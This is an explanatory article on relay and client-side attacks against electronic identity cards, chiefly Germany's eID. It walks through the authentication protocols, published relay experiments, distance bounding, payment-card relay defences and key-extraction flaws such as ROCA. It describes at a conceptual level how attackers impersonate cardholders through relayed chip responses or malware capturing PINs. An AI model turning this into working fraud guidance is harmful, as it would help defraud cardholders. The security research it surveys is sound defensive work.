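# Relay and client-side attacks on electronic ID cards, and what they imply for hardware-gated access to frontier AI

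## How an electronic ID card proves who is logging in

An electronic identity (eID) card is a national identity card with a chip that can prove the holder's identity to an online service. The chip keeps its secret keys in hardware that is hard to copy. Researchers have still logged in as other people, either by forwarding genuine responses from a victim's card over the internet or by taking over the software around the card. These attacks now matter outside public administration. AI companies tie access to some of their most capable models to identity checks and to security keys (small physical devices that hold login keys), and governments want to know who uses advanced models and chips. In each case, someone has to infer something about a person from how a remote device behaves.

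Suppose nobody can copy the chip and nobody has broken its cryptography. What else must be secure for a service to know who is logging in?

The German identity card is a convenient example because its specifications are public and unusually explicit about the purpose of each step, and researchers began studying it in 2010, the year it came out. It is also common. German authorities have issued every card with the online function switched on since July 2017, and *Digitale Identifizierung mit dem deutschen Online-Ausweis*, a German guide to the function, estimates that the number of active cards grows by about eight million a year.

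### The parts of the system

Someone who wants to open a bank account from a laptop at home can prove their identity with an electronic ID card and a reader. The card's chip communicates by short-range radio and stores the holder's name, address, date and place of birth and a few other items, along with cryptographic keys. The reader, which provides the radio link, can be a small box on a cable or the antenna of a smartphone, and some readers have their own keypad. The reader connects to the host, meaning the user's computer or phone. The host runs a program called the eID client, which displays requests, usually takes the PIN and passes messages along.

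At the other end, the bank has an identity server (eID server) that holds the bank's certificates and carries out the cryptographic exchange with the card, as set out in *German eID based on Extended Access Control v2* (2017), an overview by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). The service, here the bank's website, receives the result from the identity server and decides whether to open the account. BSI's *Technical Guideline TR-03124-1 eID-Client* (2021) divides the roles the same way, with the client acting for the user and the server for the service.

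Many login systems use a third party that checks the user and then reports to the service. The German designers left this third party out, so the card and the service authenticate each other directly. BSI explains that a central provider would be an attractive target and could track everyone's logins. Its overview does not discuss a drawback of this design, which is that no one sees enough logins to notice when a card starts being used in unusual places.

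### One login, step by step

The bank's website prompts the browser to start the eID client, which connects to the bank's identity server and displays the request. The Federal Ministry of Justice's *Act on Identity Cards and Electronic Identification* (2009), in the English text as amended to 2011, requires that the holder be able to see the service's name and address, the purpose and the categories of data before entering the PIN. The holder can remove individual items or refuse the whole request. If the holder accepts, they enter a six-digit PIN, which starts the cryptographic steps.

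It starts with PACE (Password Authenticated Connection Establishment), the protocol that checks the PIN and encrypts the link between the card and the reader or host. The PIN itself never crosses the radio link. The chip picks a random number *s*, encrypts it under a key derived from the PIN, and sends the result:

z = E(K_π, s)

Here π is the PIN, K_π the key derived from it, and E the encryption. The other device decrypts z using the PIN the user typed. If the PINs agree, both sides hold the same *s* and use it to set the parameters of a Diffie–Hellman key agreement, a standard way for two parties to establish a shared secret over a channel others can read. If the typed PIN is wrong, the device recovers a different *s*, the two sides compute different results, and the check values they exchange at the end do not match. According to BSI's *Technical Guideline TR-03110* (2010), the resulting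 session keys are strong however weak the password is, so six digits are generally enough. The guideline has since reached versions 2.20 and 2.21, and BSI still describes the protocols in the same terms.

To stop someone from guessing the PIN by trial and error, the chip blocks it after three failed attempts. The chip allows the third attempt only after someone enters a second number, which is printed on the front of the card. BSI's *Technische Richtlinie TR-03127* (2018), the German specification of the card, explains that a stranger could otherwise send wrong PINs over the radio link and lock the card without the owner noticing.

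PACE establishes that the device at the other end of the link had the right PIN, but not that the cardholder typed it. A program that had recorded the PIN earlier would pass, and so would a friend who knew it. The bank takes no part in this step. It can infer that the PIN was used only because a genuine chip will refuse an ordinary online service at the next step unless PACE was run with the PIN.

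That next step is Terminal Authentication, in which the service proves its right to read. The identity server sends a chain of certificates. The chip can check the start of the chain against a key stored on it during production, and the chain ends with the bank's own certificate, which limits what the bank may read and expires after about a day. Anyone can copy a certificate, so the chip also sends a fresh random number *r* and expects a signature in return:

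Sign(ID ‖ r ‖ Comp(PK) ‖ A)

The symbol ‖ means joined end to end. ID comes from the temporary key that the chip used in PACE. PK is a public key that the server has just generated, and Comp(PK) is a shortened form of it. A is optional extra data, such as today's date for an expiry check. The signature is therefore valid only for this session, and it commits the server to the key it will use a moment later. Cryptographers call this pattern challenge and response. One side sends something unpredictable, and only a party with the right secret key can give the matching answer.

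Terminal Authentication protects the holder by preventing unauthorised websites from reading the card. It gives the bank no information about the holder. The chip has no access to the browser, so it cannot check whether the page on the screen belongs to the bank whose certificate it has just accepted. The eID client does this by comparing the web session's certificates with the bank's authorisation, so the check is only as reliable as the software on the host.

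Now the chip has to prove that it is genuine. The server first reads the chip's public key from a file which the card manufacturer has signed, and verifies the signature. This check, Passive Authentication, exposes altered data. It does not expose a copy, because the signature would be just as valid on a counterfeit chip carrying the same file. Chip Authentication deals with copies. The server sends the temporary public key to which it committed itself, the chip confirms that it is the same one, and both sides compute a common secret:

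K = KA(SK_chip, PK_server) = KA(SK_server, PK_chip)

KA is the key agreement, SK a secret key and PK a public key. Each side combines its own secret key with the other's public key, and both get the same K. The chip's secret key never leaves the chip. The chip then uses K and a new random number to derive session keys, and returns a check value that can't be computed without K. A correct value shows the server that a genuine German card is taking part in this session.

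The bank cannot yet tell which card it is communicating with. To protect privacy, all cards of the same generation share the key that ordinary services test. A unique key would work like a serial number and let services trace a card across websites. The card sends the holder's name and birth date later, without a separate signature. The bank trusts this data because it comes from a genuine chip through a protected channel. The system therefore depends heavily on the claim that nobody can extract the key from a chip, since one extracted key would cast doubt on a whole generation of cards.

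Chip Authentication also sets up the encrypted channel between the chip and the identity server, which protects all their messages from then on. The reader and the host carry these messages but cannot read them, or alter them without being detected. The server checks whether the card has expired and compares a revocation code against a list of cards reported lost or stolen. It then reads the data that its certificate allows and the holder has approved, and sends them to the bank's website.

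None of these steps measures how far away the card is. The short radio link means that the chip must be near an antenna, but the identity server receives no evidence of that distance. A correct answer looks the same to the server whether it comes from the next room or another continent.

The bank also gets no signed proof that the card was used. Some passports let the chip sign a challenge directly. BSI explains that this worries privacy engineers because the reading device could include the date and place in the challenge, and the signature would then show any third party that the document had been there. The German card omits this function. Even if the card had it, the device's operator would supply the recorded place, so the signature alone would not prove where the card was.

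### From the card to the person

BSI counts two factors in such a login, possession of the card and knowledge of the PIN. *Die gesamte Technik ist sicher*, an analysis by Morgner and Oepen from Humboldt University in Berlin, matches these factors to protocols. PACE checks knowledge, and Chip Authentication is meant to ensure possession, on the assumption that nobody can extract the key. But the analysis shows that Chip Authentication tests only whether a genuine chip is responding. If a card is on a reader at its owner's desk, someone elsewhere can use it through a program on the owner's computer that forwards the messages. Morgner and Oepen built such a set-up and used it to read a card's data remotely. They needed a card on the reader, their own program on the victim's computer, and the PIN, but they did not break any cryptographic protocol.

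BSI writes, "As the channel is authenticated, the card holder is authenticated, too." Cryptographers have published security proofs for PACE and the protocols that follow it, which support the claim about the channel. The claim about the card holder also requires that only the holder knows the PIN, that the holder entered it for this login, that the card is with the holder, and that the web session that ends up logged in is the holder's own. The eID client helps ensure the last condition, but the cryptographic protocols don't verify any of the four.

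A bank clerk can usually confirm that a card belongs to a customer by comparing the photograph with the customer's face. An online service can't do this, because only official inspection systems, such as those of the police and border control, can read the photograph from the chip, and the law does not let even them check identities over public networks. Online login therefore relies on the PIN to link the card to its holder. In the German specification, BSI notes that when a device opens the card with the number printed on it instead of the PIN, nothing ties the card to a person, so someone must compare the photograph.

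Under the law, holders must also take reasonable measures to keep the PIN secret, and they should use the online function only in an environment that counts as secure by the state of the art, preferably with certified components. Most people probably can't judge whether their environment is secure, because a laptop with a hidden program on it looks like any other laptop.

### Proofing and authentication

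Identity proofing establishes which real person an account or credential belongs to, usually once, at enrolment. Authentication checks at each login that the credential enrolled earlier is present. The German card shows why the two should be kept distinct, though people often confuse them.

Applicants must prove their identity in person at an identity card office, using supporting documents. If doubts remain, the office can have the police take photographs and fingerprints. The office hands the card to the applicant or someone they have authorised, and the manufacturer separately posts the applicant a provisional PIN. The provisional PIN can only be used to set a new one, so neither the office nor the manufacturer needs to know the PIN used to log in.

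A later login adds nothing to the office's identity check. The bank receives the name the office recorded, possibly nine years earlier, since the card is valid for ten. If someone fooled the office, every later login will work correctly on a technical level but give the wrong identity.

The PIN ties an ID card to a person no more reliably than the procedure for resetting it. Under the 2018 specification, a holder who forgets the PIN goes back to the office, which can set a new one without the old one. Newer rules leave room for fully digital resets in future, according to a Bundestag paper. In December 2025, a proposal to send out reset letters for a fee failed to win a majority in the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments.

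The bank can use a card login for identity proofing or to recognise a returning customer. Reading the name and address from the card to open an account is proofing. When the customer returns, the bank may only need to recognise the card, and the chip can supply a pseudonym for that, a code specific to one card and one service. If the bank instead lets the customer return with a password, the card check at account opening does not protect those later logins.

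### Four kinds of attack

Copying means extracting the secrets from a chip and putting them into another device, which can then pass for the original. Replaying means recording the answer from one login and presenting it again later. A relay attack forwards live messages between a genuine card and a distant service, so that the card seems to be where the attacker is. Client-side interception means using software on the user's device to read, change or redirect an identity check.

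The German protocols protect well against copying and replay. A chip that has only the copied data fails Chip Authentication because it lacks the secret key. A recorded answer fails because the server uses a new temporary key for every login, so the old check value does not match. Neither defence stops a relay, since a relayed answer is computed with the right key for the current login.

The encrypted channel only partly protects against interception on the host. It keeps the host from reading or altering the personal data on their way to the identity server, but it does not cover what the host displays, a PIN typed on the host's keyboard, or the browser session in which the login ends. An attacker who controls those does not need to break the channel.

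### Three questions for a threat model

A threat model specifies which adversaries a system should withstand and what those adversaries can do. Much of the dispute over the German card was about threat models. Critics had described attacks on both factors before the card came out, but according to Morgner and Oepen, others dismissed these attacks as unrealistic or incomplete. People who accept every equation above can still disagree about whether an attacker will have a program on the victim's computer.

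Three questions expose such disagreements, whether they concern an ID card, an AI account or a computer chip: who is the adversary, what do they control, and is the token's holder their victim or their partner?

The adversary may be a pickpocket, a criminal group abroad, a dishonest website or a foreign state, each with different aims, patience and money. The technical outcome depends more on what the adversary controls. An attacker who controls only the network between host and bank cannot defeat the German protocols. An attacker who has stolen the card has perhaps three guesses at the PIN, and only until the owner reports the loss and the revocation lists are updated. An attacker who controls the host is in a much better position, because they may get both the PIN and access to the card for as long as it lies on the reader.

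Designers tend not to ask whether the holder might help someone else log in, because an ID card normally protects its holder and the holder wants the protection. German law allows only the holder to use the online function, and according to the Federal Ministry of Justice's text, anyone else who uses it commits an administrative offence. The protocol cannot enforce that rule. If a holder lends out the card and discloses the PIN, the borrower has both factors and every check succeeds. Defences that work for a victim can be useless here. For example, a keypad on the reader keeps the PIN away from a malicious program on the laptop, but it doesn't stop a holder from typing the PIN in for someone else.

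## Relay attacks on the contactless chip

Suppose an identity card lies on a reader in Hamburg, and an attacker in Lisbon who knows the PIN starts a login at the holder's bank. The attacker's computer forwards the identity server's Chip Authentication message to the card and relays the chip's correct check value back to the server. The attacker can't read the encrypted traffic that follows but doesn't need to, because the server decrypts the holder's name and address and sends them to the bank's website for the login session that the attacker opened.

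Every message in this exchange is genuine, and the attacker can forward them without the encryption key. Longer keys wouldn't help, because they only make the chip's answers harder to forge. In *A Practical Relay Attack on ISO 14443 Proximity Cards*, Hancke (2005) concluded that a defence has to target the two things that distinguish a relay from normal use, which are the extra time forwarding takes and the holder's unawareness that someone is using the card.

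### From postal chess to mobile phones

*Keep your enemies close* (Drimer and Murdoch, 2007) traces the relay attack to a chess trick that the mathematician John Conway described in 1976. Someone who doesn't know the rules challenges two grandmasters by post and copies each one's moves to the other, and so either beats one of them or draws with both.

In 1987 Yvo Desmedt, Claude Goutier and Samy Bengio applied the relay attack to a protocol for proving identity. Cryptographers still use their name for it, "mafia fraud". According to *An Asymptotically Optimal RFID Authentication Protocol Against Relay Attacks* (Avoine and Tchamkerten, 2008), the attack seemed unrealistic at the time. The attacker had to communicate with the victim's card while an accomplice presented a fake one elsewhere, and a stranger rarely gets that chance with a card that has to go into a slot.

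Contactless cards removed this obstacle, because they answer any nearby reader without any action by the holder. Hancke built two devices linked by radio, one to hold near the victim's card and the other to hold against the real reader. They worked up to 50 metres apart, and the parts cost well under £100. The relay added 15 to 20 microseconds to each answer, and the reader still worked normally.

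The attacker still had to get near the victim. These contactless cards have a nominal range of about 10 centimetres, but that assumes equipment that follows the standard. Kfir and Wool (2006), in *Picking Virtual Pockets using Relay Attacks on Contactless Smartcard*, calculated that an attacker's device could reach a card from up to 50 centimetres away, while the accomplice's device could be up to 50 metres from the real reader. They put no limit on the distance between the two devices.

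Identity documents came next. In *A Note on the Relay Attacks on e-passports*, Hlaváč and Rosa (2007) experimented with Czech electronic passports and were surprised to find an implementation that "actually encourages rather than eliminates these attacks". They located the weakness in the lower layers of ISO 14443, the radio standard for such chips, and asked whether the passport should have used another protocol. The Czech passport's chip could sign a challenge to prove that it was genuine and not a copy, an optional function that the German identity card omits. According to slides by Buček, Lórencz and Rosa, *Security of RFID in practice*, this function helps an attacker because signing takes a small chip a long time. Readers therefore have to tolerate delays, which gives a relay enough time to work.

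Drimer and Murdoch showed that the older cards with metal contacts were vulnerable too. With the consent of both cardholder and merchant, they put a doctored payment terminal in front of the cardholder and inserted a fake card into a real shop terminal, and the payment went through. In a separate test with a handheld bank-card reader, transactions still completed with three seconds of added delay.

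Attackers had to build hardware for a relay until Francis, Hancke and colleagues (2011), in *Practical Relay Attack on Contactless Transactions by Using NFC Mobile Phones*, ran one using only apps on ordinary phones with near-field communication (NFC), the short-range radio used for contactless payment. Roland (2013), in *Applying recent secure element relay attack scenarios to the real world*, removed the need for an attacker's device near the victim. A program on the victim's own phone accessed the payment chip inside it and forwarded the chip's answers over the network. Roland had granted the program its privileges manually, so the test did not show how an attacker would obtain them. Google changed its wallet in response, and the attack no longer worked on the June 2012 version.

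### The German card in 2010

In 2010 Max Moser and Thorsten Schröder demonstrated a relay attack on SuisseID, a Swiss token for online identification and signatures. They used software on the victim's computer to forward the USB traffic between the computer and the token over the internet. They pointed out that the German card would be open to the same attack when used with a basic reader, one without its own keypad. Morgner and Oepen found this demonstration remarkably simple, since it ignored the card's security protocols altogether.

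Their own test, mentioned in the previous section, was of the same kind. The attacker runs a separate copy of the eID client on another computer, and this copy treats the distant card as if it were on a local reader. The victim's eID client, which would normally show the holder the name of the service and the data it wants, plays no part. The attacker sees this screen instead and agrees. The client also compares the web session with the service's certificate, but this doesn't stop the attack because the attacker's browser really is connected to the bank.

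Morgner and Oepen argued for each of the three assumptions behind the attack. One is that the card is on a working reader. They estimated that an automated login takes about five to ten seconds, and an attacker could run it just before or after the holder uses the card. People don't always remove their card that quickly. The German government was also using stimulus money to put readers, most of them basic models, in people's homes.

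The attacker's program has to run on the victim's computer. Morgner and Oepen cited a 2010 magazine test in which the best antivirus product recognised only 54.9% of new malicious programs. They inferred that if enough people used the card, an attacker could infect a fair number of their computers. This is a good argument about attacks on a large population, but it is weaker for an attacker who wants one particular person's identity and may have to try for a long time.

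Finally, the attacker needs the PIN, which is easiest to capture when the holder types it on the infected computer. An attacker who knew the PIN could also relay a card lying on a pre-production reader that had its own keypad.

Besides logging its holder in, the German card could hold a key for qualified electronic signatures, which carry particular legal weight. Holders who wanted this function had to obtain a certificate from a private provider. Morgner and Oepen argued that a relay might let an attacker obtain one in the victim's name and then sign documents. Parts of the attack worked in their tests, but they could not test all of it because no provider was issuing certificates for the card yet. In November 2010 the government also began requiring providers to obtain confirmation that the applicant possessed the card, but it was unclear whether this would have stopped an attacker.

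Their work does establish that possession means less than it seems to. They write that for the German card, and for most other chip cards, the possession factor requires only the ability to access the card.

Holders can reduce this risk by keeping the card away from the reader, or in a shielding sleeve, except when they need it. This gives an attacker less time, but the card is still exposed during every legitimate use. Morgner and Oepen suggested adding a switch to the card or, more interestingly, a small display. The display would show a few fresh digits for the holder to type before the PIN, so an attacker would have to see the card to use it. Both ideas would have required a later generation of cards.

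### The Spanish card in 2022

In *Study and security analysis of the Spanish identity card*, Correa-Marichal, Caballero-Gil and colleagues (2022) used phones and generic card readers to examine a Spanish electronic identity card (DNIe) issued at the end of 2021. They tried to eavesdrop on the card and alter its data, but failed. They reported no new vulnerabilities in its contactless protocols and concluded that the protocols are secure enough in general. These results seem at first to contradict the findings above.

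Yet the same team relayed messages between a reading application and a distant DNIe. They report that a relay allows someone to read the card's basic data from any distance, though not its sensitive data. Both findings can be true because a relay breaks none of the protocols they tested. A card can therefore do well in an evaluation of whether its protocols work as intended, even if anyone can relay it. The DNIe software and chips had also passed demanding certifications.

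The Spanish result is narrower than the German one. Correa-Marichal and colleagues read data from the part of the card that works like a passport, and did not report using a relayed card to log in to a service as someone else. Their result is evidence that a recent card still responds over a relay, eleven years after Morgner and Oepen's work, but it does not show how much an impostor could do with a relayed card.

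### Measuring distance by time

Since the answers are genuine, the remaining clue is when they arrive. No signal travels faster than light, so a terminal that measures how long a card takes to answer can calculate how far away the card could possibly be. This is distance bounding. Thomas Beth and Yvo Desmedt proposed the principle in 1990, and Stefan Brands and David Chaum published the first concrete protocol in 1993. The bound is

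distance ≤ c × (t_response − t_processing) / 2

Here c is the speed of light, t_response is the time from sending the challenge to receiving the answer, and t_processing is the time the card takes to compute the answer. The formula divides by two because the signal travels to the card and back. Light covers about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so an error of one nanosecond in either time shifts the result by about 15 centimetres, more than the card's nominal range.

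ISO 14443 allows far more time than that. Hancke gives the formula for how long a reader waits for a card's answer:

waiting time = (256 × 16 / f) × 2^n

The radio frequency f is 13.56 MHz, and the card sets n, a whole number from 0 to 14, with 4 as the default. The shortest waiting time is therefore about 0.3 milliseconds, the default is 4.8 milliseconds, and the longest is just under 5 seconds. If the card needed no processing time, a signal could travel the following distances and return within the limit.

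| Time | Greatest distance it allows |
|---|---|
| 1 nanosecond | 15 cm |
| 15–20 microseconds (delay in the 2005 relay) | 2.2–3 km |
| 0.3 milliseconds (shortest waiting time) | 45 km |
| 4.8 milliseconds (default) | about 720 km |
| 4.9 seconds (longest) | about 740,000 km |

The last is nearly twice the distance to the Moon. The limits are meant to give slow chips time to finish their calculations, and are useless as a test of distance. Chips can also send a request for more time.

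Uncertainty in t_processing would reduce the benefit of shortening the limits. Drimer and Murdoch put one encryption step on a payment card at around 100 milliseconds. If that varies by 1%, the uncertainty is a millisecond, or 150 kilometres by the formula. Distance-bounding protocols avoid this problem by doing the slow cryptography in advance and timing only a trivial step.

In the protocol of Gerhard Hancke and Markus Kuhn, from 2005, the two sides first use a shared key to generate two secret lists of bits. The terminal then sends random bits one at a time and starts the clock for each. If the terminal sends a 0, the card at once returns the next bit from the first list, and if it sends a 1, the next bit from the second. A relay is too slow to fetch each answer from the distant card. An attacker can question the card beforehand and learn one bit for each round, but this is the right one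 only half the time. In the other half, the attacker has to guess. The chance of getting a round right is

1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4

and the chance of surviving n rounds is (3/4)^n, which for 32 rounds is about one in ten thousand. Avoine and Tchamkerten improved on this by making each answer depend on all the earlier challenges, so that one wrong guess about a challenge spoils the answers after it. The attacker's chance falls to (n/2 + 1) / 2^n. With 11 rounds that is about 0.3%, against 4% for the simpler protocol. The price is memory, roughly a kilobyte on the card for those 11 rounds and twice as much for each further one.

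Drimer and Murdoch built a version of the Hancke–Kuhn protocol for contact cards and argued that it needed only modest changes to cards and terminals. Morgner and Oepen judged it unworkable for the German card because they thought neither the card nor even the best class of reader could meet its requirements. One cycle of the card's radio signal lasts about 74 nanoseconds, long enough for a signal to travel 11 metres and back, so a chip that takes its timing from this signal would need extra circuitry to answer precisely enough. As a fallback, they suggested that better readers time the card's ordinary answers inside the PACE channel. They expected this to detect relays over the internet only with difficulty, because the card computes these answers much more slowly than those in the Hancke–Kuhn protocol and the reader would have to allow a wide tolerance. They still listed it as a possible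 extra protection for the card's signature function.

Roland's measurements suggest that this was slightly pessimistic for the networks of the time. A payment chip answered in about 30 milliseconds when read directly, but more than half the answers relayed over a mobile network took longer than a second. Even a crude time limit would have caught those. Networks have become faster since, and an attacker who knows about a limit can look for a quicker connection.

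Distance bounding is harder to apply to online login than to shop payments. In a shop, the terminal stands next to the customer and the bank has some reason to trust it. When someone logs in from home, the service is hundreds of kilometres away and can't measure centimetres itself, because a variation of just 20 milliseconds in network delay corresponds to 3,000 kilometres (proposals to locate AI chips by timing have the same problem). A device nearer the user has to take the measurement. In Morgner and Oepen's attack, the victim's card was within centimetres of the victim's reader, so a measurement there would have found nothing wrong. Distance bounding would protect the service only if the service could also trust that the measuring device was beside the person logging in.

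### What payment cards have adopted

Payment companies have done more against relay attacks than the issuers of identity cards, but mostly in specifications rather than in deployed products. Mastercard has had a relay-resistance protocol in its specifications since 2016. The terminal exchanges random numbers with the card and times the exchange. If the exchange takes longer than the bounds the card supplies, the terminal tries again, and after three failures it rejects the payment. In *Practical EMV relay protection* (2022), Radu, Chothia and colleagues knew of no commercial terminal or customer's card that used the protocol.

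The researchers also tested how well Mastercard's timed exchange would work. Their test card's response time varied enough with its position on the reader that a well-placed relayed card could pass for a badly placed genuine one. They defeated a different protection proposed by Visa, which did not use timing, with phones whose built-in restrictions they had removed. They suggested moving Mastercard's timed exchange down to the radio protocol, where answers need less processing and response times were much steadier.

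Radu and colleagues also relayed payments of up to £1,000 from a locked iPhone to an ordinary shop terminal. Apple Pay normally requires a fingerprint, a face scan or a passcode, which is a good defence against relays because the holder has to act. Apple had introduced a mode that skips this step so that passengers could get through ticket barriers quickly, and the attack worked with a Visa card set up in that mode. Apple and Visa each suggested that the other should fix the problem, and neither had done so when the work was published.

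Standards bodies have been working on the timing problem since. EMVCo (2022), the body that maintains the common specifications for chip payments, listed relay mitigation among the features of a new specification for contactless terminals. In 2026 it was still revising the older, Mastercard-derived scheme. EMVCo's *EMV® Specifications & Associated Bulletins* includes a May 2026 draft on relay-resistance requirements, with comments due by the end of June, and EMVCo has also announced an alternative way to measure the time. The industry has therefore agreed that terminals should time the card, but it is still settling how. The specifications don't show how many cards and terminals do so.

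Identity cards may benefit from a change to ISO 14443, the radio standard that many contactless systems use. According to *ISO/IEC Standardisation work*, a project page by researchers involved in the effort, an amendment adding relay protection had reached the stage of a draft international standard, and the researchers expected publication in 2026. The amendment could protect identity credentials and door passes as well as payments. Woerle, Lajon and Ruiz (2026) write in *Roadmap* that the NFC Forum, the technology's industry association, is investigating whether to apply the ISO mechanism to all NFC technologies. They accept that cryptography in the application cannot prevent relays on its own.

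A new standard does not protect cards already issued. German identity cards are valid for ten years, so a card issued today without the mechanism may be in use until 2036.

### From laboratory to fraud

For a long time, only researchers were known to carry out relay attacks. In 2007 the British payments association told Drimer and Murdoch that it knew of no relay attack on the country's chip cards. British banks had counted £428 million of card fraud for 2006, and Drimer and Murdoch believed that criminals had easier methods. They predicted that relays would become attractive as those methods were closed off. In 2013 Oren, Schirman and Wool still remarked on a "surprising lack of reports" of relay attacks on real contactless card systems. They thought one reason might be the risk an attacker takes by standing close to the victim.

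That risk has gone, and criminals now carry out relay attacks. *Tapping Towards Danger* (Vishnubhotla, 2026) describes malicious phone apps that forward contactless payments to criminals. One of the earliest, NGate, reached victims through phishing sites that offered an app to protect their payment cards. The app then prompted them to tap the card on their own phone. The victim provides the reader and holds the card close to it, much as in Morgner and Oepen's experiment.

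Vishnubhotla, an executive at the mobile security company Zimperium, takes the figures from the antivirus company ESET. ESET typically detected one NFC scam a week in the first half of 2024, and dozens a week by the first half of 2025. The article also reports a 35-fold increase between the first and second halves of 2025. The rise from one a week to dozens is already about that large, so the 35-fold figure may belong to the earlier period. Both companies sell protection against such attacks, and the figures count only detections by ESET's products. They show that the attacks became much more common, but they don't measure how much money people lost.

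Criminals also use relays to spend with stolen card details. Hackster.io's *"Ghost Tap" Relay Attack Makes NFC Payment Fraud Not-So "Near" Field Any More* reports that analysts at the security company ThreatFabric found criminals using and advertising a method in which they link the stolen details to Google Pay or Apple Pay and relay the payment to a distant terminal. The terminal receives genuine answers from a phone that is somewhere else. Vishnubhotla reports organised sales of such services, with user guides and customer support, and online groups of nearly 6,000 members.

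The research on eID cards reports no comparable wave of relay fraud. Both Morgner and Oepen and the Spanish team of Correa-Marichal and colleagues relayed cards in their own tests, but they cite no criminal case. The Spanish team also saw no active threats to the DNIe in 2022. This is weak evidence that such fraud is absent, because neither team was looking for it. A relayed login would also be hard to recognise afterwards, because the card would have been genuine and the PIN correct.

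Still, criminals will probably target payment cards first. A relayed payment yields goods or money within seconds, and small contactless payments need no PIN. A relayed login to a government office gives the attacker someone's data or an open session, which takes more work to turn into money. Relaying a login would be more attractive if the login gave direct access to something valuable.

### Copying the key instead

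A relay works only while the card is within range of the attacker's equipment. Once the holder takes the card away, the attacker keeps only the PIN. Someone who obtains the chip's secret key no longer needs the card and can impersonate it until the issuer notices and revokes it. Defences against one attack do little against the other. Distance bounding cannot detect a copied key in a device held next to the reader, and a chip that prevents key extraction will still respond to a relayed challenge.

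In 2017, about 750,000 Estonian identity cards were affected by ROCA, a flaw discovered by Matúš Nemec and colleagues. A widely used software library from the chipmaker Infineon generated keys for RSA, a common method of encrypting and signing, that were less random than they should have been. With enough computing time, someone could work out the secret key from the public one without touching the card. The Estonian government suspended the affected certificates that November and had holders replace their keys with keys of another type, which fixed the flaw but would not stop a relay attack.

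In 2024 researchers found an attack, called EUCLEAK, that copies cryptographic keys from YubiKeys, a popular make of security key, by taking measurements while the chip is calculating. According to heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack*, it requires the device itself, expensive equipment and some expertise. Some heise readers were alarmed because German identity cards had apparently contained Infineon chips from the same series between 2013 and 2020. BSI replied that the attack works only on Infineon chips that also run Infineon's cryptographic library, a combination German identity documents do not use. All German cards of one generation share the key that ordinary services check, so extracting it from one card would have been much more serious than copying the keys from a single YubiKey.

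## What card readers are trusted to do

Someone who relays an identity card over the internet still needs its PIN. How easily a program on the victim's computer can get the PIN depends on where the holder types it, which depends on the reader. BSI's *Anforderungen an Chipkartenleser mit ePA Unterstützung* (2010), a guideline for manufacturers, divides readers for the German card into three classes.

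A basic reader provides only the radio link. The holder types the PIN on the computer's keyboard, and the eID client on the computer runs PACE. The computer therefore handles both the PIN and the session keys that PACE produces.

A standard reader has its own PIN pad and runs PACE itself. BSI required this because an attacker might control the host. The reader has to generate all the key material internally so that the PIN stays secret even if the attacker is also listening to the radio link.

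A comfort reader adds a display with two lines of 16 characters. It also stores its own certificate and secret key, which the card checks before making a legally binding signature.

| | Basic | Standard | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the holder types the PIN | Host's keyboard | Reader's PIN pad | Reader's PIN pad |
| What runs PACE | Host | Reader | Reader |
| Secrets the host handles | PIN and PACE session keys | None, if the holder uses the pad | None, if the holder uses the pad |
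| Where the holder can see the request | Host's screen | Host's screen (reader display optional) | Reader's own display |

With all three classes, the holder's name and address stay encrypted as they pass through the host.

BSI wrote that only standard and comfort readers could guarantee that the PIN stayed secret, and that only a comfort reader could reliably show who was asking for data and what they were allowed to read. It included the basic class because Germans did not yet own suitable readers, and companies needed to know how many customers they could reach before they offered services. The first readers had to be cheap enough for people to try out, or for the government to subsidise.

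The display protects against false requests on the host's screen, but the PIN pad does not. Malware on the host could show a request from the holder's bank while the card was communicating with a different service. The holder would then type the PIN on a secure pad but approve the wrong login. Morgner and Oepen saw a related weakness as the card's biggest problem. The same chip can confirm someone's age, log them in or sign a contract, and the holder can't see which it is doing.

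### The 2010 demonstration

In August 2010, ten weeks before the card came out, the television programme *Plusminus* worked with the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, to test pre-release basic readers. According to *plusminus-Redaktion entdeckt Mängel im Sicherheitssystem des neuen Personalausweises* (2010), an announcement of the broadcast, fraudsters could easily intercept the PIN with a keylogger, a program that records what someone types.

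A month later, DW's *Good news for hackers* (2010) reported that the club had "cracked" the PIN of a test card. That wording is misleading, because the club had not broken anything in the card. Constanze Kurz, a club member, said a thief who learned the PIN could change it and lock the owner out of their own card. The thief would also need access to the card.

Officials accepted that the attack worked but disputed its importance. BSI acknowledged that malware could capture a PIN when the holder used a simple reader, but said the card was still much safer than a username and password. It told DW that it planned no additional measures. The Interior Ministry's press office told the newspaper Jungle World that the club had only installed a keylogger on an unsecured computer, and that this had nothing to do with the card. It added that an impostor would need the card as well as the PIN.

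The government took the same position in its November reply to opposition members of parliament, printed in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Sicherheitsrisiken und Kosten des neuen Personalausweises* (2010). It described the problems as general questions of internet security that did not concern the card, the readers or the software. It saw no need to recall the basic readers, which BSI considered safe as long as users took the usual precautions with their computers.

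The comparison with passwords is fair because a stolen PIN is useless without the card, unlike a stolen password, which works from anywhere. But a relay gives the attacker access to the card, and the malware that records the PIN can run on the same computer as the relay. The condition about precautions was also more demanding than it sounds. The members of parliament cited estimates that criminals were using several hundred thousand German computers without their owners' knowledge. BSI itself had identified the host computer as a potential target when it explained why better readers needed a PIN pad.

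Experts advised people to buy a reader with its own keypad, but for months none was on sale. Morgner and Oepen noted in late December 2010 that standard and comfort readers did not exist yet. BSI certified the first comfort reader on 3 March 2011, according to its manufacturer, REINER SCT (*Press release 05/11*, 2011). The members of parliament put the price of such a reader at more than €150, while the card cost €28.80. The government was subsidising up to 1,237,000 basic readers and up to 230,000 of the better ones, so about 84% of the subsidised readers would leave PIN entry to the host computer.

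### An optional PIN pad

Morgner and Oepen's relay also worked with a pre-production reader that had a PIN pad, because the reader accepted the PIN from the computer and ran PACE with it. The reader could have rejected the PIN, but it behaved like a basic reader.

BSI's guideline expressly allowed an application to pass the PIN to the reader, which would then use it as if the holder had typed it on the pad. The reason was probably convenience, since the example given was a stored copy of the number printed on the card. BSI's rule for secure PIN entry was that the PIN must not leave the reader, so this reader could accept a PIN from outside and still comply.

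Because the pre-production reader had no certificate, Morgner and Oepen repeated the test with a certified class-3 reader, the highest class in the older scheme for cards with metal contacts. This reader also let the host send PIN commands to the card without anyone touching the pad. That surprised them, because BSI had told them that the approval process for signature readers checked that the holder could verify a PIN only on the pad. Two devices are a small sample, and they wrote only that readers with a PIN pad generally seem not to enforce its use. For the German card, though, the guideline's wording makes it unlikely that the first reader was an exception.

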